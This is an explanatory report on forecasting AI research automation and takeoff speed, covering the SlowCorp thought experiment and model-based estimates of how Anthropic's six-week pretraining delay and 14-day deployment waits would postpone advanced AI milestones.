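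In Forethought's scenario, the company has enough extra compute to run all the digital researchers, and its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate. The interviewees therefore did not have to consider agents and experiments competing for the same chips, which now happens at OpenAI. They also did not separately estimate how much frontier-scale runs would slow research. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

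### The slow-corporation thought experiment

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the same question by asking readers to imagine a laboratory with far less labour than today's, because people find it hard to imagine one with far more. It asks them to compare three companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
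| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median | Today's mixture, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company with 10 million H100s and 200,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, so they would have 50 years to think in one calendar year. All three companies use the same amount of computation but differ in how much labour they can apply to it.

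The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved in its week. AutomatedCorp is ahead of NormalCorp by about as much as NormalCorp is ahead of SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks full automation would hardly help should explain why SlowCorp would not do almost as well as NormalCorp.

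One possible explanation is that real companies already balance staff and chips. The essay compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times as much water hardly improves it. In a production function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes research 14 times slower, while multiplying it by 50 makes research only 3.5 times faster. SlowCorp could therefore be hopeless even if AutomatedCorp is not impressive. If ρ is zero, both factors are about seven, and the author's symmetry holds.

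The author doubts that this matters much, because the compute used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and additional compute is still useful. One commenter replied that research is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow in the same way. The author answered that automated researchers could optimize for a smaller training run of about 10^25 FLOP, a scale at which they could do many experiments. They would then use perhaps 1,000 times less training compute, and the author estimates that the lost compute is worth a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

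The commenter accepted this as a plausible strategy but asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to learning from human feedback, tool use or reasoning models. This seems to be the strongest objection to the essay. A smaller frontier would work well for improvements that researchers can extrapolate, but a laboratory that trained models that were too small might never see the abilities it wanted to improve. The objection does not rule out the author's choice of 10^25 FLOP, though, because a run of that size is far larger than GPT-2's.

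Another commenter guessed that companies usually test new algorithms at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run, but had no inside information. The author replied that a strong version of this view would imply that past progress is irrelevant to much larger future models, but that developers still use transformers and mixture of experts.

The essay does not account for how long large training runs take. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years training a model on 50,000 H100s. The real company would have to fit the same computation into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which might not be possible. The author tells readers to ignore this difference, so the guess of 20 estimates what abundant labour might do if large runs could always be shortened. One commenter could not ignore it and found that the difficulty of running a training job ten times faster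 on ten times the chips dominated the comparison.

Another objection is that SlowCorp would fail partly because nobody had designed its methods for a company that has 625,000 H100s per researcher and cannot finish an ordinary pretraining run in a week. If AI research had always worked under those conditions, the commenter argued, frontier runs would be far more parallel and take about a day, and laboratories would have automated much more of their testing long ago. SlowCorp would still be slower than a real laboratory, but by much less than the author's factor of ten might suggest, and AutomatedCorp's advantage would shrink too. The commenter thought AutomatedCorp could probably adapt its own methods, because it would have 50 years of working time to do so.

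## Simulations of delayed frontier runs

If large training runs set the pace of AI research, postponing one by six weeks should delay all later progress by about six weeks. If they don't, the laboratory should recover most of the lost time through the research it does in the meantime. The share of the delay that carries through to later progress therefore tests the two views. A laboratory can't both start a run on time and postpone it, but forecasters can simulate both cases and compare the dates of later progress. A decision by Anthropic gave them a reason to try.

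### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment projects.

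Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, and to let a government agency extend it.

### How the takeoff model represents training

The published estimates of what these measures would achieve come from a model by the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows one leading AI project from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its main inputs are the project's staff and its compute, some of which goes to experiments, some to training and some to running AI workers. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the project completes, which is its throughput. Research taste, the skill of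 choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much it gets out of each. Leaving out constants, the core of the model is

R = taste × throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

E = C × S.

R is research effort, S is software efficiency, C is all the training compute the project has used so far, and E is effective compute. As in Davidson and Houlden's equations, a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. More effective compute produces AI with better coding skills and taste, which speeds up research and so increases effective compute further. Better coding helps less and less, because the project runs short of compute for experiments. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough to keep progress accelerating.

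The model therefore includes a compute bottleneck, but in these equations the bottleneck does not depend on large runs. All experiments, whether small or near-frontier, count towards a single throughput. Training has no start, finish or minimum duration. C grows continuously, and a new algorithm immediately makes all past training more valuable, as if the laboratory could retrain its AI instantly and for free. One variant applies each new algorithm only to later training, much like Davidson's retraining model, but it still treats training as one continuous run.

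The project tracks several milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than they are.

### Where two to three days comes from

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) a day after Amodei's essay. It estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

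A rough calculation with the equations above gives a similar answer. Suppose C grows fivefold a year and S threefold, so E grows 15-fold. At that rate, the last six weeks account for 17% of all the training compute used so far, so a six-week pause leaves C 17% lower than it would have been. Training then resumes on a cluster that has kept growing. A year later C would have been five times as large, and the missing compute is only 3.4% of it. Effective compute makes up a gap of that size in just under five days at today's pace, or in two and a half days if software progress has become three times as fast. The variant gives about two and a half days even at today's pace. (These figures leave out the research lost because the AI was slightly weaker in the meantime.)

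The published model covers a single project, so competition does not explain the small figure. If rivals carry on as usual, Anthropic's delay would have even less effect on when someone first reaches a dangerous capability.

The delay is only days mainly because research continues during the pause, so S keeps growing. Lifland says explicitly that the pause does not stop R&D. If it had, the delay would have been weeks.

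The laboratory could reduce the delay further by reusing the chips it frees, which the calculation does not assume. Suppose the run would have taken a quarter of the research chips. Moving them to experiments would give the other work a third more compute and speed up software progress by about 15%, if labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of 1. Over six weeks this would recover more than half of the loss. Some reuse seems likely, because OpenAI's researchers quickly found other work for Astra's chips.

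### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period has a much larger effect in the same model. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait before using each new model in research postpones superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's estimates for earlier milestones are consistent with theirs.

| Measure | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to ASI (Gould and Bostock) |
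|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | not given |

Lifland gives the 60- and 90-day results as a single range, so the split between the last two rows is approximate. The agreement shows that both teams used the model similarly, but it does not make the model more likely to be right.

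The waits add up because each new model helps to build the next. If the first model enters use late, the second is finished late and then has to wait too. But each wait slows research by less than its full length, because researchers continue with the best model they are already allowed to use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind.

A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose every new model requires the same amount of research, the first takes 90 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. The table shows the day the laboratory finishes each model.

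| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 150 | 155 | 170 |
| 3 | 190 | 199 | 230 |
| 4 | 217 | 231 | 270 |
| 5 | 234 | 253 | 303 |
| 6 | 246 | 270 | 330 |

During each 14-day wait, the laboratory works at two thirds of the speed the new model would allow, so it loses a third of the wait, or 4.7 days. Over five waits, it loses 23 days in total. It would have lost 70 days if research had stopped completely during the waits.

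The 60-day wait causes 84 days of delay, less than four times the delay from the 14-day wait, even though each wait is more than four times as long. This happens because later models arrive so quickly that their waits overlap. Gould and Bostock's results have the same pattern, with 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the short wait and 2.1 for the long one.

The real effect could be smaller. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier and does not bind other companies.

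### Delaying a run or delaying its use

The six-week delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but postpones progress by less than a tenth as much. This is partly because, in Lifland's simulations, the delay happens once, while the wait applies throughout takeoff. If a laboratory paused pretraining for six weeks in every 26, it would permanently lose 23% of its training compute. By the earlier calculation, that would put it about 35 days behind at today's pace, close to how long the 14-day wait delays superintelligence.

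The two measures also slow different parts of the loop. Postponing a run leaves the laboratory with less training compute for a while, but the laboratory's researchers keep their tools and accumulate improvements that the run can use later. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this backlog an algorithmic overhang. A waiting period lets training continue but slows the research, so fewer improvements accumulate.

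The overhang is one reason annawang would block the use of a new model rather than the training of the next one. The other is that developers would submit fewer versions for safety testing if each submission delayed training. Under this proposal, a developer would register each version with an auditor and could use it only for safety tests during a fixed period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90.

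If the bottleneck-shift view is right, the overhang matters less, because many changes in the backlog would fail at full scale. The equations do not account for such failures, because every gain in S takes full effect immediately.

### Whether six weeks is substantial

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He argues that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay to its next release could halve that lead. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, because a company's lead over its rivals can shrink even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

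A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to post-training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third argued that the delay was only part of what Anthropic was giving up, since it had also moved researchers to safety work. Lifland's estimate probably leaves out most of the effect of moving those researchers, because it covers only the training delay. However, in a model where experiments are short of compute, losing 100 people would not slow research much.

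Other critics accept that the measures are real but think they are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated an upper limit on the total delay from the 14-day waits. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an uncontrollable AI and that no progress would happen during the waits. The result was 84 days, which is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure but which he still considers hopelessly inadequate.

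Gould and Bostock compare the measures with Amodei's goal. They quote him as saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even a 60-day wait would add only about four months. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research itself while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

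### The assumption that would reverse the result

The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Its forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, Lifland expected full automation of coding around mid-2032. By November 2026, the group's median date for TED-AI, a later milestone, was July 2027. An error in the date may not spoil an estimate of a delay's effect, because it affects the simulations with and without the delay similarly. An error about how training works is more serious, because it changes the effect of the delay itself.

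Models with other structures produce very different results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In its model, if the growth of compute halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A six-week halt in the growth of all compute would therefore delay progress by the full six weeks, but delaying one training run would delay progress less, since experiments could continue.

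ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, comes closer to modelling large runs. In this variant of the AI Futures Project's model, the laboratory runs its best small-scale result at full scale, and only part of the gain survives. AI quickly gets better at choosing results that will transfer, so this step does not hold progress back for long. Progress is slower because AI takes longer to learn whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is harder to measure. With slow learning of this kind, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, and with fast learning it arrives in June 2027. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, far more than any of the waits.

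For Anthropic's delay, the crucial assumption is that AI keeps improving without a finished large run. Suppose instead that the AI researchers improve only when a new run finishes, and that the laboratory uses the previous model until then. The loss is

days lost = delay × (1 − old pace / new pace),

where the two paces are the speed of research with the old model and with the new one. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 42-day delay costs 14 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay costs 38 days, and if the old model can't do the research at all, it costs all 42. Repeating the delay for every generation would add up as the waits do.

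In the AI Futures Project's model, the AI in use improves almost as fast during the pause as it would have otherwise, so the estimated delay is only two to three days. That estimate depends on the assumption about improvement during the pause and can't serve as evidence for it. Assuming instead that only a new pretraining run can produce the next important ability would give a delay of nearly six weeks.

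A laboratory could measure the ratio of the two paces. During each 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers will work with the old model even though the new one is ready, and then they will switch. Comparing how much they get done before and after the switch would give a rough estimate, though two weeks is a short time to measure research progress.
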